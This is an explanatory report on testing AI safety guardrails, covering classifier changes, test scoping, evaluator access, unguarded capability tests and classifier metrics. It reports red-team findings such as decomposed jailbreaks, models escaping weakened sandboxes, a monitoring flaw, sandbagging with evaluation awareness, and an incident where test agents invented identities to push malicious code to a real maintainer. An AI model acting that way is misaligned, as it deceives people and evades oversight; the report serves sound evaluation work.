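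The Anthropic system card adds that Fable 5.1 had a wider safety margin than Fable 5, because the new model was better at cyberattacks, but produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. A wider margin can coincide with fewer false positives if the classifier has become more accurate or if Anthropic has moved whole categories from blocked to allowed. Anthropic reported making the second change.

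The implied gap between the public and restricted products on ExploitBench also grew, from about 5 points to about 7 out of 16. With guardrails off, Mythos 5.1 averaged 12.61 points, up from 10.75 for Mythos 5. Anthropic again gave no separate score for the public product and treated it as nearly equal to its cybersecurity fallback, which was still Opus 4.8.

The choice of fallback matters because the models differ widely in their ability to write exploits. In a test of writing exploits for the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98.0% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Opus 4.8 had succeeded in 8.8% in June. If Anthropic had moved blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 5, as it did for biology, users could have received much stronger help, unless Opus 5's own guardrails blocked those requests too.

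Anthropic tested the new configuration against attacks again. It had revised its automated attack test by removing two tasks, adding seven and using a newer grading model, so it also ran the revised test on Fable 5. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 were comparably robust. The contractor Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and got no complete exploit from it alone. In four sessions, however, its testers produced a working exploit by giving Fable 5.1 harmless-looking pieces of the task and using a weaker model for the critical steps.

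The retests also showed a weakness in the model itself. Without a system prompt or production guardrails, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, down from 96.94% for Fable 5. With the claude.ai system prompt, their rates were nearly equal, at 99.53% and 99.54%. Testing only the website would have missed the decline, which mattered most to developers who use the API without a system prompt.

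### Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that early testing recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, and Anthropic considered the safeguards as robust as before.

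If the two biology reductions are combined, Fable 5.2 may block about 9% as many biology requests as Fable 5 did at launch (15% of the original number, reduced by a further 40%). This is a rough estimate because Anthropic measured the reductions at different times, on different models and perhaps on different mixes of requests.

Some of the changes in 5.2 were in the model's own behaviour. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from other systems, and gave them tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. A new misuse classifier alone is unlikely to explain such a drop, and results from the older models would have been a poor guide to the new model's behaviour.

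### Which earlier results remained valid

The following table assumes that Fable 5's weights did not change between June and August.

| Change | Earlier results that still applied | Earlier results that needed replacing |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June: visible fallback for AI-development requests | Tests of the unguarded model; tests of the cybersecurity and biology classifiers | Tests of how Fable 5 handled AI-development requests |
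| 30 June: new cybersecurity classifier | Tests of the unguarded model; tests of the biology classifier | The share of sessions with a fallback; false positives in coding; attacks on the cybersecurity guardrails |
| 7 August: retrained biology classifier | Tests of the unguarded model; tests of the cybersecurity guardrails | Misses, false positives and jailbreak tests in biology; complete-system scores on biology tasks |
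| 1 September: Fable 5.1 | Tests of any text-only classifier that Anthropic kept unchanged | Tests of the unguarded model, its probes and the complete system; the 99% figure for Amazon's technique |
| 9 November: Fable 5.2 | Tests of any text-only classifier that Anthropic kept unchanged | Tests of the unguarded model, its probes and the complete system; block rates from Fable 5.1 |

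## Deciding what a safety test must cover

Whether a test result still holds after the system changes depends on what the test covered. Testers and developers agree on the coverage beforehand in a scope, a document that specifies the harm to look for, the attacker to assume, the system versions to test, the access testers need, and who may publish the results.

Marlow is a hypothetical chatbot that a company sells to the public as a writing assistant. The company fears that criminals will use it to write messages impersonating banks. Marlow consists of a refusal-trained model, an input classifier, an exchange classifier and a less capable fallback model.

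### From a policy to a testable requirement

Marlow's terms of use forbid fraud, but a red team can't test a rule addressed to users. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for evaluating misuse safeguards. The first is to rewrite such rules as requirements on the safeguards. In the institute's example, a ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. The institute also recommends stating which attackers the requirement covers and what the developer assumes about them.

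Marlow might require its safeguards to stop a user from obtaining a ready-to-send bank-impersonation message. The attacker might be someone with an ordinary account, no knowledge of AI and a day to spare. Safeguards that stop this person may not stop a criminal group with stolen accounts and its own software. The company also needs a numerical limit, because the safeguards would almost certainly fail a requirement to prevent every such message. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

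In the second step, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. System safeguards stop people with access to the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards stop attackers from gaining that access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other protections working over time. Marlow's classifiers and refusal training are system safeguards, its identity checks and account bans are access safeguards, and its procedure for retraining classifiers on newly reported jailbreaks is a maintenance safeguard. The institute leaves out protection against theft of the model.

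This division groups refusal training with classifiers, so a company that uses it should also record which safeguards are in the weights. Otherwise, it won't know which results to discard when it retrains the model or replaces a classifier.

The third step is to gather evidence by red-teaming, running the safeguards on fixed sets of examples, or using automated attacks. The institute wants outsiders either to gather some of this evidence or to assess what the developer gathered. It accepts red-teaming of all the safeguards together or individually, so a developer could follow the advice without ever testing a guardrail by itself. A combined test may be enough to decide whether to launch Marlow. But if the company later replaces the exchange classifier, it will have to repeat the whole test, because it never measured how much the old classifier contributed.

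Fourth, the developer plans regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that worked at launch. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to do so. The institute recommends showing this justification to third parties and publishing a version of it, redacted if necessary. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues is one detailed justification. The institute's full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions for developers to answer.

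### The access testers need

Someone who attacks Marlow through its website can see that it declined a request, but often can't see why. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access into black-box (sending prompts and reading answers), grey-box (seeing some of the internals) and white-box (full access). The table applies these levels to questions about guardrails.

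| What the tester wants to know | Access needed | Level |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do when nothing filters it | The unguarded model, or a helpful-only model to remove refusals as well | Black-box |
| Whether a classifier blocked a request | A switch that turns the classifiers off | Black-box |
| Which classifier blocked it | Each classifier's response to the request and the answer | Grey-box |
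| How a classifier performs apart from the model | Direct access to the classifier | White-box |

A tester who can turn the classifiers off can partly make up for not having logs of which layer blocked a request. If Marlow declines a request with the classifiers on and answers it with them off, a classifier probably caused the block. The tester has to repeat both runs several times because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If one switch controls both classifiers, the tester still won't know which one to attack next.

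Testers may also need access that lets them look for conventional software flaws. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that early access helped the testers understand how the system was built. They found two software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless because of the product's other protections. They then combined these with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A test limited to software flaws, or to attacks on the model, would have missed it.

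Testers also need time. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about one week. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones.

The longer a test runs, the more likely the developer is to change the system before it ends, especially the guardrails. Anthropic announced two changes to Fable 5's guardrails in the three weeks after launch, so a 20-day test that began on launch day could have covered three configurations. A scope should either freeze the configuration or require the developer to log the date and time of every change. It should also name the exact model, because companies don't always use the same guardrails throughout a product family. When OpenAI announced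 GPT-5.6, it described layers of safeguards whose exact configurations vary across models.

### What laws and standards require

The most important questions in setting the scope of a safety test are whether the developer must test the model without its mitigations, whether it must test the guardrails, and whether a guardrail change requires a new assessment or report.

| Text | Model without mitigations | Guardrails | After a guardrail change |
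|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Outside evaluators get the version with the fewest mitigations, with exceptions | Yes, including under attack | New report only if the change materially undermines the case for accepting the risk |
| California's SB 53 (law) | Silent | Developer must describe its approach, but the law sets no test | Silent on guardrails; new report for a new or substantially modified model |
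| US executive order of 2 June 2026 (voluntary for developers) | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| NIST and CAISI (voluntary) | By agreement with the developer | By agreement with the developer | No binding trigger |
| OWASP guide (voluntary) | Recommends testing the model, with no duty to remove mitigations | Recommended | No binding trigger |

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) goes furthest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce those rules. The code's safety chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk, not to AI systems, but it still covers guardrails because it counts the filtering of inputs and outputs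 among its safety mitigations. Signatories accept that they should assess their mitigations continuously, and they agree to test them against attacks such as jailbreaks.

Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and mitigations before release, according to the law firm BCLP. They must update it when they have reason to think their case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Removing a biology classifier would probably require an update, while a small threshold change probably wouldn't. The developer makes this judgement first, so the scope of a safety test should define in advance which guardrail changes require an update.

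California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks and use third parties to check mitigations, but it lets developers choose the tests. A new or substantially modified model requires a new public report, but the law doesn't state whether adding a classifier modifies the model. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, so changing a guardrail outside the weights probably doesn't count as a modification. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point to two further duties. SB 53 requires developers to send summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models to the state, by default every three months. Illinois' SB 315 requires a yearly independent audit of compliance, which could expose a company that breaks its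 own promises about retesting.

*Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the US executive order imposes no licensing, pre-clearance or permitting. The order sets up classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* adds that developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Outsiders can't check whether the classified tests run with guardrails on or off, and a review before release can't cover a guardrail that the company changes afterwards. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Randolph Barr of Cequence Security similarly says that risks such as prompt injection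 (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads) evolve after deployment.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, expects the order to build on CAISI's voluntary agreements to evaluate models before release. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose 2025 draft guidance on misuse of foundation models recommends measuring dangerous capabilities and red-teaming safeguards. The 2025 red-teaming guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security advice, separates testing of the model from testing of its implementation, which includes guardrails.

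None of these texts requires a developer to run a new assessment just because a guardrail changed. Developers and testers who want that requirement have to write it into their own agreement.

### What access evaluators get

On 30 June 2026, Anthropic promised to give selected US government partners early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that the partners can evaluate the capabilities and test the guardrails before broad release. Anthropic also promised to share the new safeguards it builds after a significant jailbreak, so that the government can test them independently. This commitment suits guardrail testing well because it covers repairs as well as launches, but it does not extend to evaluators outside government.

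Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks evaluators need to know how a model was trained and how its safeguards work.

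Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A favourable SecureBio report is weaker evidence than a favourable METR report of the same quality, because Anthropic could have blocked SecureBio from publishing an unfavourable one.

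In June, OpenAI gave METR a useful pair of configurations, the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version that apparently had no guardrails. It also gave METR the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post (METR, 2026).

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other research organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The company offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The assignments are narrower than that list suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of them:

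- Apollo examines whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.
- Transluce reviews tests of the models' alignment.
- Goodfire analyses the models' internals during training.

The four assignments focus on training and internal use, and none covers the filters that screen ChatGPT users' requests. Good results from all four would not show how strong those filters are.

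Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff can study a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, but it keeps editorial control and will report which requests OpenAI declined. It takes no payment, and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee receives the unredacted findings.

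OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected to OpenAI's power to approve assessors' staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had also noted the lack of standards. But Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's, so the critics are right that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise.

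### Objections to wide access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues acknowledge that, with wide access, a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model in a cyberattack, and that leaked notes on a classifier's weaknesses would help attackers. They recommend logging activity, using accounts that expire automatically, and giving access through an API, which keeps the weights on the developer's servers. These measures protect the weights better than they protect the findings, since a tester may remember a working jailbreak. However, a company can retrain a classifier after such a leak.

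Companies also worry about trade secrets. The probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can reveal details of its architecture, and evaluators who work with several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest vetting, company-managed devices and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They cite a US rule that bars certain senior bank examiners, for one year, from working for banks they supervised.

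These precautions don't settle what evaluators may see or publish. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. In its first assessment inside Anthropic, for example, METR found that changing one setting could cause the monitoring software to misclassify traffic from internal AI agents, making monitoring much less likely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

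Guardrail tests often require less sensitive access. A switch that turns the guardrails off and a label naming the layer that blocked a request reveal little about how a company trained its main model. Classifier scores are riskier, because an attacker could use them to learn which rewordings bring a request closer to passing. Companies could give switches and labels to many testers and scores only to a vetted few, without first resolving every dispute about access to source code and training data.

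Developers also risk embarrassment or legal trouble when evaluators find that a safeguard failed despite the company's public assurances. Charnock, Williams and colleagues say developers largely have to accept this risk, since the purpose of the evaluation is to find such failures. They mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish, but companies could then withdraw whenever the results were bad, which would defeat much of that purpose. Narrow redactions are a better protection, provided the evaluators can explain how the redactions affect their conclusions.

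### A scope for Marlow

The figures below are invented, and a company worried about a graver harm than fraud would need stricter ones.

| Part of the scope | Marlow's entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | A message that impersonates a bank and is ready to send |
| Attacker | One person with an ordinary paid account, fluent English, no AI expertise and eight hours |
| Not covered | Stolen accounts, theft of the weights, other kinds of fraud |
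| Requirement: complete system | Fewer than 1 in 100 attempts produce the harm |
| Requirement: input classifier | Misses at most 10% of harmful test requests and blocks at most 0.5% of harmless ones |
| Requirement: exchange classifier | Misses at most 5% of harmful answers and blocks at most 0.5% of harmless ones |
| Requirement: refusal training | No pass mark; testers report the refusal rate with guardrails off |
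| Requirement: access safeguards | At least 19 of 20 attempts to return after a ban fail |
| Requirement: maintenance safeguards | Staff check each reported jailbreak within one working day |
| Configurations | The unguarded model, each classifier alone, and the complete system with fallback |
| Testers' access | A separate switch and scores for each classifier; a log naming the layer that blocked each request and the model that answered |
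| Time | 20 business days, with no changes except urgent repairs |
| Publication | Testers publish 30 days after reporting to the company, which may redact working jailbreaks but not results |
| Later changes | The company tells testers about any change to the configuration record, and they mark the results it affects |

The limit for the complete system determines how many attempts the testers need. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance that 300 independent attempts would all fail would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 failures would be fairly strong evidence that the rate is below 1% for attempts like those in the test. Failures on 300 rewordings of a single prompt would be much weaker evidence, because one weakness or strength in the classifier could determine all the results.

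The testers attach a configuration record to their results:

| Component | What the testers used |
|---|---|
| Main model | Marlow 4.2, the same weights throughout |
| Input classifier | Version 11, threshold 0.65 until day 6 and 0.60 afterwards |
| Exchange classifier | Version 7, threshold 0.45 |
| Policy text | Fraud policy, third edition |
| System prompt | Version 18 |
| Fallback model | Marlow Mini 2.1, with the same exchange classifier |
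| Interface | Website, ordinary paid account, web search off |
| Urgent repairs | Lower input threshold on day 6; testers reran the 40 earlier requests that the input classifier had let through |

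## Testing the model with its guardrails switched off

A test without guardrails measures how much harm a model could help with if every guardrail failed or the company removed or loosened them. Companies need to know this before deciding how much protection a model requires. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes thresholds at which a model could enable serious harm unless its developer adds safeguards. A test run with those safeguards on can't show whether the model has reached such a threshold.

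### Unguarded and helpful-only models

A model with its guardrails switched off still has its refusal training, while a helpful-only model should answer everything. Which one to test depends on the failure the tester is looking for.

| Failure | Version to test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company loosens a classifier, or a fault disables it | Unguarded model | Users would still run into the refusal training |
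| An attacker gets past both the guardrails and the refusal training | Helpful-only model | Refusals in the test would hide help that this attacker could get |
| A thief copies the weights and retrains them | Helpful-only model | Further training can weaken or remove the refusals |

Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5.1 with the guardrails off. One passage of the September system card describes the model as having no safeguards, but refusals still lowered scores in expert red-teaming, trials with human participants and some automated biology tests. For several of those scores, Anthropic used a helpful-only version saved earlier in training.

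The helpful-only version was an imperfect substitute. It still occasionally refused or underperformed on harmful biology tasks, and Anthropic suspects it was more prone than the released model to overconfident plans. A gap between the two versions' scores could therefore come from refusals or from some other difference in training. Testers can check which by giving both versions harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If the scores match on the harmless tasks, refusals are the more likely cause of a gap on the harmful ones.

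Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI gave government testers two versions of it, one that was representative of the launch model and one that refused fewer cybersecurity requests. Experts at CAISI used the first version and switched to the second when the first refused. With this method, most of the evidence comes from a model close to the one the public will use.

### Choosing tasks and effort

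The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) begins with a specific path to harm and builds tasks around it. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) recommends imitating the attacker's level of skill, for example by taking prompts from recorded conversations with inexperienced users. Marlow's testers would ask for a bank-impersonation message as an ordinary customer might, without specialist terms. They would also need tasks for each part of the fraud, because AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly even between areas of cybersecurity.

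Some harmful tasks are too dangerous to attempt, so testers substitute a safer task that needs similar skills, such as exploiting a flaw that the software's maker has already fixed. They then have to show that success on the substitute is evidence about the real danger.

Testers also need to give the model suitable tools and put in enough effort, or the test will underestimate its ability. AISI gives models software tools, adjusts their prompts and settings, and may fine-tune them for the task. It develops these improvements on tasks it doesn't score, because tuning a model on the test itself would exaggerate the model's ability.

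Giving a model more attempts can matter as much as giving it better tools. On AISI's expert-level cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 66.7% of the time with one attempt and 90.5% with five, counting a task as solved if any attempt worked. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit. Simple reminders can also help. Mythos 5.1 scored 12.61 points on ExploitBench when the testing software prompted it to continue whenever it stopped early, and averaged 11.80 without those reminders.

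A success proves that the model can do the task under the test's conditions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats demonstrated capabilities as a lower bound. A failure is weaker evidence that the model can't do the task, since another prompt or a larger budget might have worked.

### Separating refusals from failures

Suppose a tester gives an unguarded model 100 harmful tasks. It completes 40, fails at 25, and refuses 35. Reporting a success rate of 40% treats every refusal as inability. Leaving out the refusals gives 40 out of 65, or 62%, but assumes that the refused tasks were no harder than the others. Without that assumption, the model might be able to do anywhere from 40% to 75% of the tasks. Giving the 35 refused tasks to a helpful-only model would narrow the range.

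Sorting the answers is harder than this example suggests. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusals on safety grounds from answers in which a model says it lacks the tools or access it needs. One answer can do both, so the researchers recorded the two separately and reported how often they overlapped. They counted an unexplained "no" as a refusal, but not an answer that mentioned only a lack of ability.

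Partial refusals are another problem. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) used a language model to filter out refusals before grading the remaining answers for harm. At first the filter also removed answers that declined a request but went on to give general information about the harmful topic. The researchers changed the filter's instructions to keep any answer that still addressed the request, because a polite refusal at the start doesn't make the rest of an answer harmless.

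A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research found no sandbagging by GPT-5.5 in its tests. But in 52% of the samples from one test that rewarded low scores, the model's reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that it was being evaluated. This makes the result less reassuring, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

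### A browser test with safeguards off

Anthropic's Firefox test, in which Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98.0% of trials, shows how much a capability score depends on the task. Anthropic and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, built the test from 50 categories of crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in version 147 of the browser. Mozilla fixed the underlying flaws in version 148. The model receives the crashes and must turn one into code that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. A complete exploit earns 1 point, and partial control of the program earns 0.5.

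Each model had 250 trials, five for each category. Mythos 5 produced 221 complete exploits and Opus 5 produced 131, but Opus 5 gained at least partial control in 87.2% of trials, close to the 90.0% for Mythos 5. A tester who checked only for at least partial control would have found the two models almost equal and missed a large difference in their ability to finish an attack.

The test environment contained Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's process sandbox and other defences, so an exploit that worked there would not necessarily work against a user's browser. The model also started from known crashes and did not have to find a flaw itself.

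Anthropic also ran a test without that head start. It gave Mythos 5.1 about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, with every known flaw fixed and no clues about where to look. The model made some progress in 78.7% of trials but reached the top score, control over what the program does next, on only 17 targets. These projects differ from Firefox in many ways, so the known crashes don't explain the whole gap. Still, a 98% success rate on supplied crashes is a poor estimate of how often the model could attack software from scratch.

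### Comparing the model with people and existing tools

A capable model adds little danger if an attacker could do just as well with a search engine. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off, although their refusal training presumably remained.

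Over eight weeks, participants worked on tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals and equipment but no protocols. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial does not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Fewer people finished, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74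 to 2.62.

The models already outscored experts on biology benchmarks, but this had not led to large gains for beginners. One likely reason is that beginners often can't tell when an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are well over a year old.

Asking people how much a model helped them is a poor substitute for a control group. In Anthropic's September tests, five PhD biologists worked with AI specialists on a plan to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team worked without it. In the laboratory trial, people without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it helped.

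Small expert panels have a similar problem. Anthropic asked specialists to rate Mythos 5.1's help with chemical weapons scenarios from 0 to 4. Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.

### Containing the test

Testing without guardrails can cause harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July test in which AI agents tried to solve a challenge on a simulated computer network. AISI ran the test 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' cybersecurity classifiers off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 agents took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents took the other two.

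In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The activity began on 25 July, three days before AISI's general security monitoring noticed suspicious traffic. Staff then stopped the tests within about an hour.

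Switching off the classifiers was only one of several contributing choices. Faulty instructions made the task seem impossible to some agents unless they went beyond its intended scope. AISI also had not told the agents to stay away from real people and was not monitoring the runs live. It is now restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and checking that the intended solution works. These precautions would be sensible even with the classifiers on, because a classifier built to detect misuse by people may not detect an agent exceeding its instructions.

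Testers also have to protect what the model produces. A working exploit is as dangerous in a test log as anywhere else, so testers should restrict access to the logs and publish scores without the exploits. Before releasing their trial, Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess the risks of publishing it.

### How tests of the guarded system mislead

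Testers who measure capability only through the finished product can mistake strict guardrails or refusal training for a weak model. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) avoids this by reporting refusal and usefulness as separate scores. In one of its tests, several models refused every task, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max gave the same one-sentence refusal each time. A usefulness score of zero for such a model would not measure its skill.

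Fallback produces a different error, because the score may measure another model. A tester who missed the handover from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8 would underestimate what Fable 5.1's weights can do. If Anthropic then chose a stronger fallback, the tester might think Fable 5.1 had improved.

Jailbreaking the product and then measuring what it can do may not solve both problems, because a jailbreak can make the model itself perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly under normal conditions, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another.

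Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Opus 4 normally scored 49.2 percentage points above that. The first attack reduced this margin to 7.3 points, about 15% of its usual size, and the second reduced it to 24 points, about 49%. A tester who used the first attack to measure the model's scientific ability would have concluded that it had very little.

The results also show that some successful jailbreaks are more useful to an attacker than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability, so future jailbreaks may not reduce it as much as current ones do. The reduction may also differ on harmful tasks, which GPQA does not test.

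### Whether only the deployed system matters

Critics of these tests can fairly point out that the public never uses the unguarded model. If the guardrails work, a frightening capability score describes harm that no customer can cause, and publishing it may alarm people for no reason. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, partly supports this view, warning that measuring knowledge alone overstates risk because a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to share them. AISI also cautions that its July test conditions do not reflect public access, and the incident shows that unguarded testing has drawbacks.

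But *FUSE* also warns against relying on refusals. A model that refuses most harmful requests can still give dangerous help with the few it answers. The potential harm from those answers depends on the model's capabilities, which a count of refusals does not measure.

Capability test results also remain useful when the guardrails change. For example, when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology guardrails in August, earlier tests of the unguarded model still described what it could do, assuming the weights stayed the same.

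Testers need an unguarded model to judge the guardrails. When Cunningham and colleagues paid red-teamers to attack their classifiers, they counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. Without this comparison, they could not have told a detailed answer from one that the jailbreak had ruined.

Testing a closed model without its guardrails also matters beyond the company that built it, because the results give early warning of capabilities that may soon be freely available. AISI found that recent models with downloadable weights matched the cybersecurity performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, and anyone who downloads the weights can run them without guardrails.

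A high score stays valid longer than a low one. Once a model has built a working exploit, later changes to its guardrails don't remove that ability from its weights. A model that failed could succeed with better tools or more computing power, without any retraining. Developers who rely on a low score to justify light guardrails therefore need to repeat the test as tools improve.

A high capability score from a test without guardrails doesn't show what users can obtain from the deployed model. Two companies could deploy identical weights, one with a filter that misses 1 in 1,000 harmful requests and the other with a filter that misses half. Their models would have the same capability score, but the risk to the public could be very different. To estimate that risk, developers also need evidence about the guardrails.

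## Testing a guardrail by itself

To test a classifier separately, testers run it on exchanges that people have labelled and compare its outputs with the labels. The resulting rates of misses and false positives depend heavily on the examples the testers chose.

### Preparing and running the test

Marlow, the hypothetical writing assistant, has an exchange classifier that should stop messages impersonating banks. Its testers need three kinds of examples. Harmful examples pair a request for such a message with an answer that supplies it. Harmless examples come from ordinary use, such as writing cover letters and birthday poems. Borderline examples are harmless but resemble fraud, such as a bank employee's draft of a real notice to customers or a charity's leaflet about bank scams.

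Each example includes a saved answer, so the main model doesn't have to write a new one. If the guardrail is a probe, the main model still has to process every example.

People can disagree about what counts as harmful, and this affects the measured error rates. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Granite Guardian*, had three people label each of 7,000 exchanges for IBM's guard models, then combined the labels in two ways. Under the strict rule, at least two people had to call a prompt unsafe, while under the relaxed rule one was enough. If only one person objected to a prompt, a classifier that allows it is right under the strict rule and wrong under the relaxed one. Testers should choose the rule before they see any results.

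Testers should save the classifier's scores as well as its decisions, so that they can calculate the results at any threshold without running the classifier again. A guard that is a language model often answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text is harmful, and its score comes from the probabilities it gives to those two words. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

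The threshold should be chosen on different data from the final test, because a threshold tuned on the test examples will look better than it is. When Kramár and colleagues tested probes for Gemini, they chose thresholds using ordinary prompts unrelated to coding, then tested on coding prompts.

### Detection, false positives and precision

Three measures describe a classifier's performance at a given threshold:

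- Detection rate = harmful exchanges flagged ÷ all harmful exchanges
- False-positive rate = harmless exchanges flagged ÷ all harmless exchanges
- Precision = harmful exchanges flagged ÷ all exchanges flagged

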